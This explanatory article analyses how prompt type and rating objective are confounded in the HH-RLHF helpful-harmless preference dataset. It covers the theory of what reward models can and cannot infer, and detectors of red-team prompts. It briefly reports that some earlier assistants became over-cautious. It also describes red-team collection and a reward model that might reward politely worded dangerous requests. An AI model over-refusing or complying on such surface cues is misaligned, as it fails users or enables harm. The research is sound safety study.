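# Correlation between prompt type and preferred response in helpful–harmless preference data

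## How the two halves of the data were collected

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, a program trained to continue text, so that its replies suit the people who use it. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they would pick, and the language model is trained to produce replies that the second model scores highly. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic described HH-RLHF, which became one of the best-known collections of such comparisons. HH stands for "helpful and harmless", and the collection combines two datasets. In one, people asked an AI assistant for help and marked the more helpful of two replies. In the other, people tried to provoke the assistant into saying something harmful and marked the more harmful reply, which the researchers then treated as the rejected one.

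Each half of the data has its own type of prompt and its own standard for judging replies, so prompt type and standard are correlated. Anyone who can identify the prompt type also knows which standard the rater applied, and can often guess whether the preferred reply complies with the request or refuses it. A model trained on the combined data can learn the same pattern. The dataset is old for the field but still in use. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) counted over 1,000 citations and more than 200 models trained on it, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still treats it as a standard benchmark.

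### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two candidate replies and a label that records which reply a person preferred. The prompt is usually more than a single question. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the prompt is the whole conversation so far, which always begins and ends with a human turn, and each reply is a possible next turn by the assistant.

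A reward model learns from many such pairs to give any reply a single number, its score. (Bai and colleagues call it a preference model.) A formula due to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, published in 1952, connects scores with choices. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the replies and $r(x,y)$ for the score. Then the probability that a person prefers the first reply is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

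Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point corresponds to winning about 73% of the time, a lead of two points to about 88%. Training adjusts the model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{w}) - r(x,y^{l})\big),$$

where $y^{w}$ is the winner of each pair and $y^{l}$ the loser. A pair whose winner leads by two points adds 0.13 to this sum; a pair whose winner trails by two points adds 2.13.

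The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding the same prompt-dependent quantity to both scores therefore leaves every probability unchanged. Giving low scores to all replies that follow a hostile prompt thus does not lower a reward model's loss. Information about the prompt lowers the loss only where it changes the ranking of the two replies, for instance by favouring the cautious reply after one sort of prompt and the fuller reply after another.

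Once trained, the reward model replaces the human raters. The assistant writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to produce higher-scoring replies, with a small penalty for diverging from the initial model. For this stage, Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from the preference data and 369,000 that a language model had written to imitate human ones. The reward model gives each reply a single score, whatever the prompt. Its only input is the text of the conversation, so it can only infer from that text whether helpfulness or harmlessness matters more for a given prompt.

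### One interface, two sets of instructions

Bai and colleagues hired paid online workers rather than specialists as raters, recruiting most of them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and others on Upwork. About twenty workers soon produced some 80% of the data. The researchers reviewed these workers' dialogues, mainly for sophistication and variety, and kept working with the people whose dialogues they liked. This group of "select" workers grew to around thirty. A wider pool from Mechanical Turk received mostly red-team tasks, on a looser schedule, so the two collections differ somewhat in who wrote them as well as in their instructions. The researchers did not filter workers by the quality of their labels, and when Anthropic's researchers rated a sample of pairs themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

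Both collections used nearly the same chat window. The worker typed a message, saw two replies from the same model or from two different ones, and picked one on a scale that also recorded the strength of the preference. The conversation then continued from the picked reply. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons at the weakest setting of the scale and weighted the rest equally.

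In the helpfulness version, workers asked the assistant for advice, gave it a text-based task, or simply talked to it, and then picked the more helpful and honest reply. These prompts are called assistance prompts. A longer guide warned workers not to reward invented facts and web addresses. It also told them that the assistant should politely refuse requests for help with anything highly inappropriate.

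The other version was for red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weak points. Prompts written for this version are red-team prompts. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes this work in detail. The instructions asked workers to "make the AI behave badly" and to get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Workers wrote a short description of their plan before each attack and rated the attack's success from 0 to 4 afterwards. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a task of five such conversations. About 50 of the 324 participants produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and a few of them saved effort by reusing a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another.

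At each turn the red-teamer picked the *more harmful* of two replies. Using those picks as preferences would train a reward model to favour harm, so Ganguli and colleagues trained their models to predict which reply the red-teamers had found *less* harmful. In the joined dataset, the reply that the red-teamer picked is therefore the loser of its pair.

*CLHA* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a different training method, prints two mild examples that illustrate the contrast. When somebody asks how to make an omelet, the preferred reply asks whether it should look like a typical omelet or like something completely different, while the rejected reply remarks that omelet making involves physical and social activity. The preferred reply is not very helpful, and the paper uses it to illustrate noisy data, but it does take up the request. When somebody asks for the home address of an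 actress, the preferred reply declines, citing privacy, and the rejected reply takes up the request by starting to supply an address.

### Sizes, models and what Anthropic released

The researchers collected the data in three tranches and changed the assistant each time. For the base tranche, workers talked to a context-distilled model, trained to behave as if a long set of example dialogues with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant preceded every conversation. For the second tranche, the researchers added rejection sampling, in which the model wrote several replies, most often sixteen, and workers saw only the ones that an early reward model scored highest. For the third, "online" tranche, workers talked to assistants trained with RLHF, with a new version roughly every week for about five weeks. The counts below are rounded figures from Bai and colleagues, and the shares are calculated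 from them.

| Tranche | Source of the replies | Helpfulness pairs | Red-team pairs | Red-team share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 49% |
| Rejection sampling | Best of several replies | 52,000 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Online | RLHF-trained models | 22,000 | 0 | 0% |
| All | | 118,000 | 44,000 | 27% |

Because of the difference shown in the last column, the style of the replies is a clue to the objective, separate from anything in the prompt. About 95% of the red-team pairs contain replies from the earliest model, against 37% of the helpfulness pairs. Conversely, a pair whose replies come from a later model is a helpfulness pair about 97% of the time. The later replies also differ in character, as Bai and colleagues' final reward model scored the helpfulness replies higher in each successive tranche. Using only the base tranche largely removes this clue,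 because the same model wrote nearly all of that tranche's replies in both collections.

When Bai and colleagues published their paper, only the helpfulness data were public, and they promised to release the rest later. The public version that Fang and colleagues used has four subsets. Three hold helpfulness pairs, with 43,835 training examples from the base tranche, 52,421 from rejection sampling and 22,007 from the online phase. The fourth holds 42,537 harmlessness pairs, whose name indicates that they come from the base tranche. No subset corresponds to the 2,000 or so red-team pairs from rejection sampling, so Anthropic either left them out or included them in the base subset, though they are too few to matter much.

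Studies that report training on HH-RLHF can use rather different mixtures, depending on which subsets they load. With all four subsets, red-team pairs make up about 26% of the training data. The 2026 paper *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* reports 35,908 harmlessness and 34,873 helpfulness examples after dropping the long ones. Those counts appear to cover the base subsets alone, and the red-team share is just over half.

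Anthropic also published 38,961 red-team conversations in August 2022, as whole transcripts with the attackers' ratings, not pairs of replies. Nearly 8,000 of them are attacks on the later, RLHF-trained assistants, although the online tranche of preference pairs contains no comparisons from red-teamers.

### How a choice feeds into the next prompt

A worker's pick both produced a label and determined which text the conversation would continue from. Bai and colleagues note that, as a result, helpfulness conversations go "up" in desirability as they proceed, and red-team conversations go "down".

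In a four-turn red-team conversation, the first prompt is a single message from the worker. The second prompt adds the more harmful of the first two replies, which the dataset records as the rejected reply in that pair, and the worker's attempt to push further. By the fourth turn, the prompt contains three such rejected replies. In a helpfulness conversation, the earlier replies in the prompt are the preferred ones. With about four comparisons per conversation, roughly three-quarters of pairs have at least one earlier reply in the prompt, which carries some evidence of the instruction the worker was following. Even if the opening message could have come from either collection, two turns later it may be easy to tell which one the conversation came from.

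Ganguli and colleagues give two reasons for asking workers to choose the worse reply. Showing two replies and keeping the worse one doubles the attacker's chances of catching bad behaviour at each turn, and it produces pairs for training a harmlessness model. Bai and colleagues add that they wanted users to be able to trick and exploit the models fully, which suited their other work on harmful behaviour. In early versions, they had asked workers to try to provoke harm while picking the least harmful reply, which sometimes confused the workers and led to errors in the data.

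Even so, Bai and colleagues came to regret the choice. Because the conversations always moved in a more harmful direction, the data contained few examples of a sophisticated answer to a harmful request after the first turn. The researchers wanted the assistant to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining what was wrong with the request and perhaps talking the person out of it, but it could learn mostly what not to do from this data. A flat refusal was enough for a good score, and some of their earlier assistants became over-cautious. Bai and colleagues advised others to have workers pick the reply that moves the conversation in the more beneficial direction, and planned to do the same.

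That advice would have only partly broken the link between the prompt and the standard of judgement. It would have stopped the drift, so red-team conversations would no longer fill up with the worst available replies. But the link would remain as long as only the people who write red-team prompts judge the replies to them, and judge them for harmlessness. It would loosen only if "more beneficial" meant helpful as well as harmless, so that raters weighed both on the same prompt. Bai and colleagues write of choosing "the best possible response", which could be read that way.

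### Prompt type, objective and preference direction

Three things vary in these data, and discussions of them often run together.

*Prompt type* is the collection that a pair comes from, assistance or red-team, regardless of the prompt's tone. Chehbouni and colleagues found red-team prompts with nothing adversarial in them, such as a question about whether time only flows forward. Assistance prompts can also sound bad, since Anthropic suggested that its select workers ask for help with harmless tasks such as turning an angry email full of curse words into a friendly one. How often the text still reveals the type has to be measured.

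The *objective* is the standard by which the rater compared the two replies, either helpfulness or harmlessness. In practice, it was set by the instruction on the screen, and neither instruction kept strictly to one standard. The helpfulness guide called for polite refusals of highly inappropriate requests, and the select workers received a message suggesting that red-teamers treat factual errors about important matters as a form of harm.

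*Preference direction* is the behaviour that wins the pair: complying with the request or declining it.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar put a number on the tie between the first two. Code the objective as $C$, with 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and code the prompt type in the same way, with 0 for assistance and 1 for red-team. Then

$$\rho = P\big(\text{type}(X) = C\big)$$

is the share of pairs whose objective matches their prompt type. Such pairs are consistent, and the rest are inconsistent: a red-team prompt with a helpfulness label, say. The original data have $\rho = 1.0$. In experiments with equal numbers of examples for each objective, $\rho = 0.5$ means that prompt type and objective are unrelated.

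The correlation is a confound in the statistical sense because the worker's task influenced both the prompt the worker wrote and the reply the worker preferred. A difference between preferences on red-team prompts and on assistance prompts could come from the prompts, because people want different things from an assistant in the two situations, or from the instructions, because the raters were answering different questions. Researchers cannot separate the two explanations using the original pairs, because these include no red-team prompts with helpfulness labels and no assistance prompts with harmlessness labels.

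The value of 1.0 follows from the collection procedure and is not an estimate. The same person wrote each prompt and judged the replies, in one window and under one instruction, and nobody passed a conversation to a rater who had the other instruction. Collecting ten times as much data in the same way would have given 1.0 again.

The objective is less closely tied to which kind of response wins. In the omelet pair and the address pair, the winning response matches the objective, but a harmlessness label does not guarantee that the winner declined the request. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 winning replies from the red-team half. Only 11.8% refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed by misunderstanding the question, repeating it or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had won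 because the alternative was worse.

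## Theory: what a learner can and cannot infer when the prompt reveals the objective

A reward model that can infer the rater's instruction from the conversation predicts the recorded choices better. But it can still attribute those choices to the wrong cause, because the original data look the same whether raters favoured cautious replies because of the harmful requests or because of the instruction.

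### How a prompt can affect a comparison

Any score splits into a part that depends on the prompt alone and a part that also depends on the reply:

$$r(x,y) = f(x) + g(x,y).$$

Subtracting the scores of two replies to the same prompt gives

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = g(x,y_1) - g(x,y_2),$$

and $f$ has dropped out.

The term makes no difference later either, when the reward model trains the assistant, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the initial assistant and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty on departing from it. The assistant that best balances reward against the penalty is

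$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding $f(x)$ to every score multiplies both the exponential and $Z(x)$ by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$, and the two factors cancel.

The prompt can therefore influence a comparison only by changing how much some feature of the reply is worth. Let $d(y)$ be 1 for a reply that complies with the request and 0 for a reply that declines it, and suppose that

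$$r(x,y) = f(x) + w(x)\,d(y).$$

Let $w(x)$ be the margin by which a model scores a reply that complies with prompt $x$ above one that declines. A model routes if it scores replies by one rule on prompts that look harmful and by another on the rest, which here means that $w(x)$ is negative for prompts that look harmful and positive for ordinary ones.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that such interactions are normal and that purely additive effects are rare. In their example, readers want a summary to be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so the same length can count in favor of a reply to one prompt and against a reply to another.

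A style that both replies share works like part of the prompt. A flat bonus for the style of the later, RLHF-trained assistants would cancel out when the replies are compared, since both usually have that style. But a model could still use the style as a sign that the pair came from the helpfulness collection, and give compliance a higher score.

### A worked example

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of assistance and red-team pairs, and every pair has one reply that complies and one that declines. The complying reply wins in 80% of the assistance pairs and 20% of the red-team pairs.

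Over the whole dataset, the compliant response is preferred in half the pairs. A model that ignores the prompt can do no better than a margin of zero, which gives 50% accuracy and an average loss of $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$ per pair.

Now give the model the prompt type. On assistance pairs, the best margin is the one that makes the predicted probability equal to 0.8:

$$w = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = +1.39.$$

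On red-team pairs the best margin is −1.39. Accuracy rises to 80%, and the loss falls to

$$-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2 = 0.500.$$

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved a general version of this. Whenever the Bradley–Terry formula can represent the preferences, a model that minimises the loss reproduces the probability of each preference given the prompt.

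A real prompt may leave some doubt about the objective. If, given the prompt, the objective is helpfulness with probability $q$, the compliant response is preferred with probability $0.8q + 0.2(1-q)$, which determines the fitted margin.

| Probability that the objective is helpfulness | Probability that complying wins | Fitted margin for complying |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | +1.39 |
| 90% | 74% | +1.05 |
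| 70% | 62% | +0.49 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 26% | −1.05 |
| 0% | 20% | −1.39 |

Even if every prompt points to one objective or the other with only 90% confidence, the model reaches 74% accuracy and a loss of 0.573. This achieves 62% of the reduction in loss that perfect knowledge of the prompt type would bring.

The result also depends on the share of red-team pairs. If they made up 26% of the data, as in the full public release, and the invented win rates stayed the same, complying would win 64% of all pairs. A model that ignored the prompt would then score complying 0.59 higher on every prompt, including red-team prompts.

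The sign of the margin affects the trained assistant more than its size does. By the formula for $\pi$, a margin of $w$ multiplies the odds of complying by $\exp(w/\beta)$, so if $\beta$ is 0.1, a margin of +1.05 multiplies them by about 35,000. An assistant trained to that optimum would almost always comply, although raters chose the refusal in 26% of such pairs.

In real data, few of the preferred replies in the red-team half are refusals on safety grounds, so whether a reply complies or declines explains only part of the difference between preferred and rejected replies. The real gain from routing could therefore be well below the gain in the example.

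### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. In most datasets, this includes the rater's identity and lapses of attention. In the combined HH-RLHF data, it also includes the objective.

They model it by letting the value of a reply, $u(a,z)$, depend on the reply $a$ and on the hidden context $z$. For each value of $z$, the rater picks the better reply. The dataset does not record $z$, so the reward model can learn only the average result:

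$$p(a,b) = P_z\big(u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big),$$

with ties counting as half a win. What ranking does a reward model derive from these averages? Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it ranks replies by Borda count, after the eighteenth-century voting rule of Jean-Charles de Borda. A reply's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the other replies.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for a single prompt under ideal conditions: the model has the true win rate for every pair of candidate replies, and it can give each reply any score it likes. At the minimum of the loss, no small change in a reply's score can improve the fit. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for each reply $a$,

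$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b).$$

The right side is the number of rivals that $a$ beats on average, and the left side is the model's prediction of that number. The prediction rises with $r(a)$, so a reply with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry later found it independently.

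The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose, for example, that a questionable request has three possible replies: a full answer, a refusal that explains the problem and offers something else, and a flat refusal. Raters who judge helpfulness rank the full answer first, the explained refusal second and the flat refusal last. Raters who judge harmlessness rank the explained refusal first, the flat refusal second and the full answer last. Helpfulness is the objective for 60% of the labels, and each pair of replies is compared equally often.

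| Reply | Against the full answer | Against the explained refusal | Against the flat refusal | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Explained refusal | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Flat refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The full answer beats each of the other replies in a direct comparison, but the explained refusal has a higher average win rate. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these win rates puts the explained refusal 0.31 points ahead of the full answer. The fitted model would predict that the explained refusal wins 58% of their direct comparisons, but it wins only 40%. Halpern and colleagues expect this kind of compromise from Borda count, which favours broadly acceptable replies over divisive ones.

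The rule ignores how much is at stake, even if its outcome here may be welcome. Raters judging harmlessness would put the full answer last whether it was mildly rude or could get somebody killed, so the labels would be identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues make the same point with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which saves the majority a little time at a great loss to the minority.

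No algorithm can recover the missing information from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with two replies and two equally common contexts. One reply is always worth 0. The other is worth +3 in one context and −1 in the other, for an average of +1. If those values change to +1 and −3, the average becomes −1, and the first reply is now the better choice on average. The comparison data are the same in both cases because each reply still wins half the time.

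An even split also doesn't show why raters disagreed. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that forced choices from anonymous raters determine only the average preference. A 50–50 result could come from two groups with firm and opposite views, from raters who all choose at random, or from raters who would have declined to choose if the form had let them. Asking the same rater twice would separate firm disagreement from chance, because people with settled views make the same choice again. HH-RLHF records only one worker's choice for each pair, so its data can't be used for this test.

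### When the prompt stands in for the objective

The Borda count theorem rests on an assumption that the original HH-RLHF data do not satisfy. Siththaranjan and colleagues draw the hidden context from the same distribution whatever the reply under judgement. In HH-RLHF, the objective depends on the prompt. For a given prompt $x$, the preference that the model learns is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(C=c \mid x)\; P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, C=c),$$

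where $C$ is the objective. If the prompt makes one objective nearly certain, one term of the sum takes almost all the weight, and there is hardly anything left to average. The objective still counts as hidden by the definition, since nobody supplies it as an input, but the model can work it out from an input that it does have. Averaging returns on prompts that could have come from either collection, and there the mixture of objectives follows the odds that the text suggests.

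Siththaranjan and colleagues ran into this problem when they first trained preference models on the original labels. The models judged harmful prompts by harmlessness and the rest by helpfulness. To study a hidden objective, the researchers had to relabel half the data using the opposite objective.

This holds only for prompts like those in the training data. The probabilities $P(C=c \mid x)$ describe how paid workers wrote under two instructions. A member of the public who wants something dangerous has received neither instruction and may ask politely. A model that has learned to associate politeness with the helpfulness collection will assign a high value to complying with that request, and the training data contain nothing to correct this.

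### The objective as a common cause

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar frame the problem as one of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what would have happened under other circumstances. The treatment is a prompt with two replies, and the outcome is the rater's choice. Each rater has a potential outcome $L(x;y,y')$ for every possible treatment, which is the choice that rater would make if shown prompt $x$ with replies $y$ and $y'$. The data include this outcome only for the pairs the rater judged, but a reward model has to predict choices on texts that nobody has judged.

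Inferring unseen choices from recorded ones requires assumptions. One is unconfoundedness, which means that the pairs a rater judges are unrelated to the choices the rater would make. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar illustrate a violation with doctors and lay people. Doctors ask more specialised questions, which draw replies full of jargon, and they like such replies more than lay people do. A model trained on both groups' choices could learn to favour jargon in answers to specialised questions, even when a lay person asks one.

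In HH-RLHF, the objective plays the part of medical training, as the common cause of the prompt and the choice.

The standard remedy is to hold the common cause fixed and compare only choices made under the same objective. This is possible with HH-RLHF, because the name of each subset reveals the objective. (A smaller source of confounding would remain, as the wider pool of workers received mostly red-team tasks.) But holding the objective fixed brings in a second requirement, overlap: every objective must occur with every type of prompt. In their notation,

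$$0 < P(X=x,\,Y=y,\,Y'=y' \mid C=c) < 1$$

for every prompt, pair of replies and objective. HH-RLHF fails this test, since it contains no inconsistent pairs.

Statisticians know the tension between the two requirements from other fields. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) explain in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* that recording more about each case makes it more plausible that no common cause is missing, but also makes the case's treatment easier to predict. They prove that under strict overlap, where every case has at least some fixed chance $\eta$ of receiving each treatment, no classifier can predict the treatment with accuracy above $1-\eta$.

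Their bound applies here if we take the objective as the treatment and the prompt as the background information. If a classifier can tell the objective from the prompt 95% of the time, $\eta$ cannot exceed 0.05. Some prompts must then have at most a 5% chance of being paired with one of the objectives, and data pairing those prompts with that objective will be scarce. The classifier's accuracy is therefore also a measure of how weak the overlap is.

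Overlap cannot hold literally in a collection of conversations, because most prompts occur only once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore restate it in terms of underlying features, such as the topic of the prompt or the factual accuracy of the reply. Latent sufficiency means that these features capture everything in the texts that affects how raters value a reply. Latent overlap means that every combination of the features occurs under every objective. If both conditions hold, and there is no confounding once the objective is fixed, a model can predict choices on a new conversation from old conversations with the same features.

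Latent overlap may survive even when the text completely reveals the objective. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study a related problem, how an email's politeness affects how soon the reply comes. The text of an email determines whether it is polite, so it is impossible to compare polite and rude emails with identical text. They therefore discard the parts of the text that only reveal the tone and keep the parts that also affect the outcome in other ways, such as the subject. If the remaining information no longer determines the tone, the comparison becomes possible.

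A model can safely discard some of the clues in red-team prompts, such as a reused template, which identifies the collection but has no bearing on which reply is better. The harmfulness of a request also helps to identify the collection, but a model cannot safely discard it because it matters to the choice between replies. If harmful requests hardly ever occur with helpfulness labels, latent overlap fails for these requests, which matter most.

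Weak overlap can reduce accuracy even when some overlap remains. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, which scores replies separately for truthfulness and instruction-following. They picked the winner of each pair by weighting truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, and varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs in which one reply was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. A learner can infer how much each quality counts only from pairs with such a conflict, and under a normal distribution their share of the training pairs drops from 50% to 14% over that range. Because the experiment correlated two features of the replies, it supports the general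 mechanism more than any particular claim about prompts and objectives.

### Why the inconsistent pairs stay undetermined

The worked example can show what $\rho = 1$ leaves open. Let $t$ be 1 for red-team prompts and 0 for assistance prompts, let $c$ be 1 for harmlessness and 0 for helpfulness, and suppose that the margin for complying is

$$m(t,c) = a + bt + kc.$$

Here $b$ is the effect of the prompt and $k$ is the effect of the objective. The assistance pairs have $t=c=0$, which gives $a = 1.39$. The red-team pairs have $t=c=1$, which gives $a+b+k = -1.39$, and so $b+k = -2.77$. The data determine the sum of the two effects but not either effect separately.

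| Assumed explanation | $b$ | $k$ | Margin on red-team prompts, judged for helpfulness | Margin on assistance prompts, judged for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt matters | −2.77 | 0 | −1.39 | +1.39 |
| Only the objective matters | 0 | −2.77 | +1.39 | −1.39 |
| Each accounts for half | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows fit the original data perfectly but make quite different predictions about the inconsistent pairs. The model also makes the inference easier by assuming that the two effects add. Letting them interact would introduce another unknown without providing more data.

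A larger dataset of the same kind would not help, because the loss is a sum over the pairs in the data and doesn't depend on predictions about combinations that never occur. The result from Pukdee and colleagues likewise guarantees the right probabilities only for comparisons that occur in the data. Data with $\rho$ slightly below 1 would help in principle. At $\rho = 0.99$, a dataset of 100,000 pairs would contain about 1,000 inconsistent ones, enough for a rough estimate of the two effects in this simple model.

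The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also suggests that when a unit is certain to receive one treatment, it may not be meaningful to ask about its outcome under the other. The original data do not contain that outcome, but Anthropic could have obtained it by showing a red-team conversation to a second worker and asking which reply was more helpful, so this doubt has little force here.

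### Three reward functions that fit the same data

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) illustrates the same difficulty with a simple example. A person repeatedly chooses between a large red box and a small blue one, and always picks the large red one. We cannot tell from these choices whether the person likes large boxes or red ones.

In HH-RLHF, at least three properties go together on the prompt side: whether the request is really harmful, whether the text has surface signs of the red-team collection, and whether the rater was judging harmlessness. Surface signs include insults, a familiar template, or a run of bad replies earlier in the conversation. Imagine an idealised version of the data in which the three always coincide. Let $h(x)$, $s(x)$ and $c$ equal 1 when the corresponding property is present and 0 otherwise. Using the margins from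 the worked example, one can write down three reward functions:

$$r_{\text{harm}} = 1.39\,\big(1-2h(x)\big)\,d(y)$$
$$r_{\text{surface}} = 1.39\,\big(1-2s(x)\big)\,d(y)$$
$$r_{\text{objective}} = 1.39\,(1-2c)\,d(y)$$

Each scores complying 1.39 higher than declining when its own property is absent, and 1.39 lower when it is present. On the idealised data they give identical scores, with 80% accuracy and a loss of 0.500, so testing on held-out pairs from the same collection could not tell them apart. The three properties can combine in eight ways, but the data contain only the two combinations in the top rows of the table.

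| Request | Wording or context | Objective | Harm rule | Surface rule | Objective rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Ordinary | Helpfulness | Comply | Comply | Comply |
| Harmful | Red-team signs | Harmlessness | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| Harmful | Ordinary | Helpfulness | Decline | Comply | Comply |
| Harmless | Red-team signs | Helpfulness | Comply | Decline | Comply |
| Harmless | Ordinary | Harmlessness | Comply | Comply | Decline |
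| Harmful | Red-team signs | Helpfulness | Decline | Decline | Comply |
| Harmful | Ordinary | Harmlessness | Decline | Comply | Decline |
| Harmless | Red-team signs | Harmlessness | Comply | Decline | Decline |

The harm rule is presumably what a developer wants. A model following the surface rule would help with a politely worded dangerous request and refuse to tone down an angry email full of curse words. Only a model that receives the objective as an input, like the reward models of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, can use the objective rule. With the objective set to harmlessness, a model following that rule would prefer a refusal even when somebody asks how to make an omelet. An ordinary reward model has to infer the objective from the harmfulness of the request, its surface signs, or both.

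If the labels cannot distinguish between these rules, the rule a reward model learns must depend on something else. A reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model, and training may settle on whichever signal that model already represents most clearly. For a capable language model, this signal might well be harm itself, but good accuracy on HH-RLHF would not be evidence that the reward model had learned to detect harm.

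Prompt type and objective are less perfectly aligned in the real data than in the idealised version. The harmless questions that Chehbouni and colleagues found in the red-team half fill the rows for harmless requests judged for harmlessness, and they give a learner some evidence for distinguishing a request's harmfulness from the objective. The rows for harmful requests judged for helpfulness are harder to fill, because workers in the helpfulness collection would need to have asked for harmful things. Even then, a preference for refusing could reflect that collection's guide, which calls for polite refusals, as much as the worker's own idea of what is helpful.

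Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that their conditions are sufficient for learning the right preferences but not strictly necessary, so a learner may still succeed without overlap. Weaker conditions may be enough, particularly when the learner can draw on data from several sources. A second dataset with a different link between prompts and objectives could rule out some of the reward functions consistent with HH-RLHF. Extra information about each choice could also rule some out. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters for a short reason, as does *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. A reason such as "this one gives out a private address" indicates why the worker rejected a reply, which the choice alone does not.

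## How strongly the prompt predicts the objective and the winning reply

To guess from a prompt alone how the winning reply behaved, a learner has to recognise which collection the prompt came from and know what tended to win there. The collection determines the objective by construction (ρ = 1.0), so recognising one amounts to recognising the other. The links from wording to collection and from collection to winning behaviour have to be measured, and they differ a good deal in strength.

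### From the wording to the collection

Bai and colleagues suspected that a reward model trained on both halves "may essentially be learning to first classify the data" before it scores the replies. They also measured how easy that classification is, while studying whether an assistant could refuse strange or harmful requests without any examples of harmful ones. To do this, they tried to detect red-team prompts purely by their distance from assistance prompts.

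When a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent the text. The researchers took the activations of many assistance prompts from one layer and calculated their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. For a new prompt with activations $v$, the Mahalanobis distance is

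$$D(v) = (v-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu).$$

This distance accounts for how activations usually vary. Suppose there are only two activations, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A prompt one unit above the mean on both has a distance of about 1, because the two normally rise together. A prompt one unit above the mean on one and one unit below on the other has a distance of 20.

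Bai and colleagues got better results from a variant that they call the simplified relative Mahalanobis distance. It subtracts a second distance, which uses only the variances and ignores the correlations:

$$S(v) = (v-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu) - (v-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1}(v-\mu).$$

In the example, the second distance is 2 for both prompts, so their scores become about −1 and 18. The variant gives high scores to unusual combinations of activations and low scores to prompts whose activations are merely large. It beat the ordinary distance at every layer of every model tested.

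The detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen red-team prompt higher than a randomly chosen assistance prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Larger models did better, and in the large models the middle layers did best. The detector was built without any red-team prompts, and its highest AUROC, about 0.85, came from the middle layers of a model with 52 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers).

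Ten red-team prompts made a large difference. For this version, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the language model's activations and left the model unchanged. They duplicated the ten prompts to balance the thousands of assistance prompts, and repeated the procedure with five random sets of ten.

| Model | Red-team examples | AUROC | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 billion parameters | 0 | 0.85 | 77% |
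| 13 million parameters | 10 | 0.86 ± 0.01 | 78% |
| 52 billion parameters | 10 | 0.94 ± 0.02 | 86% |

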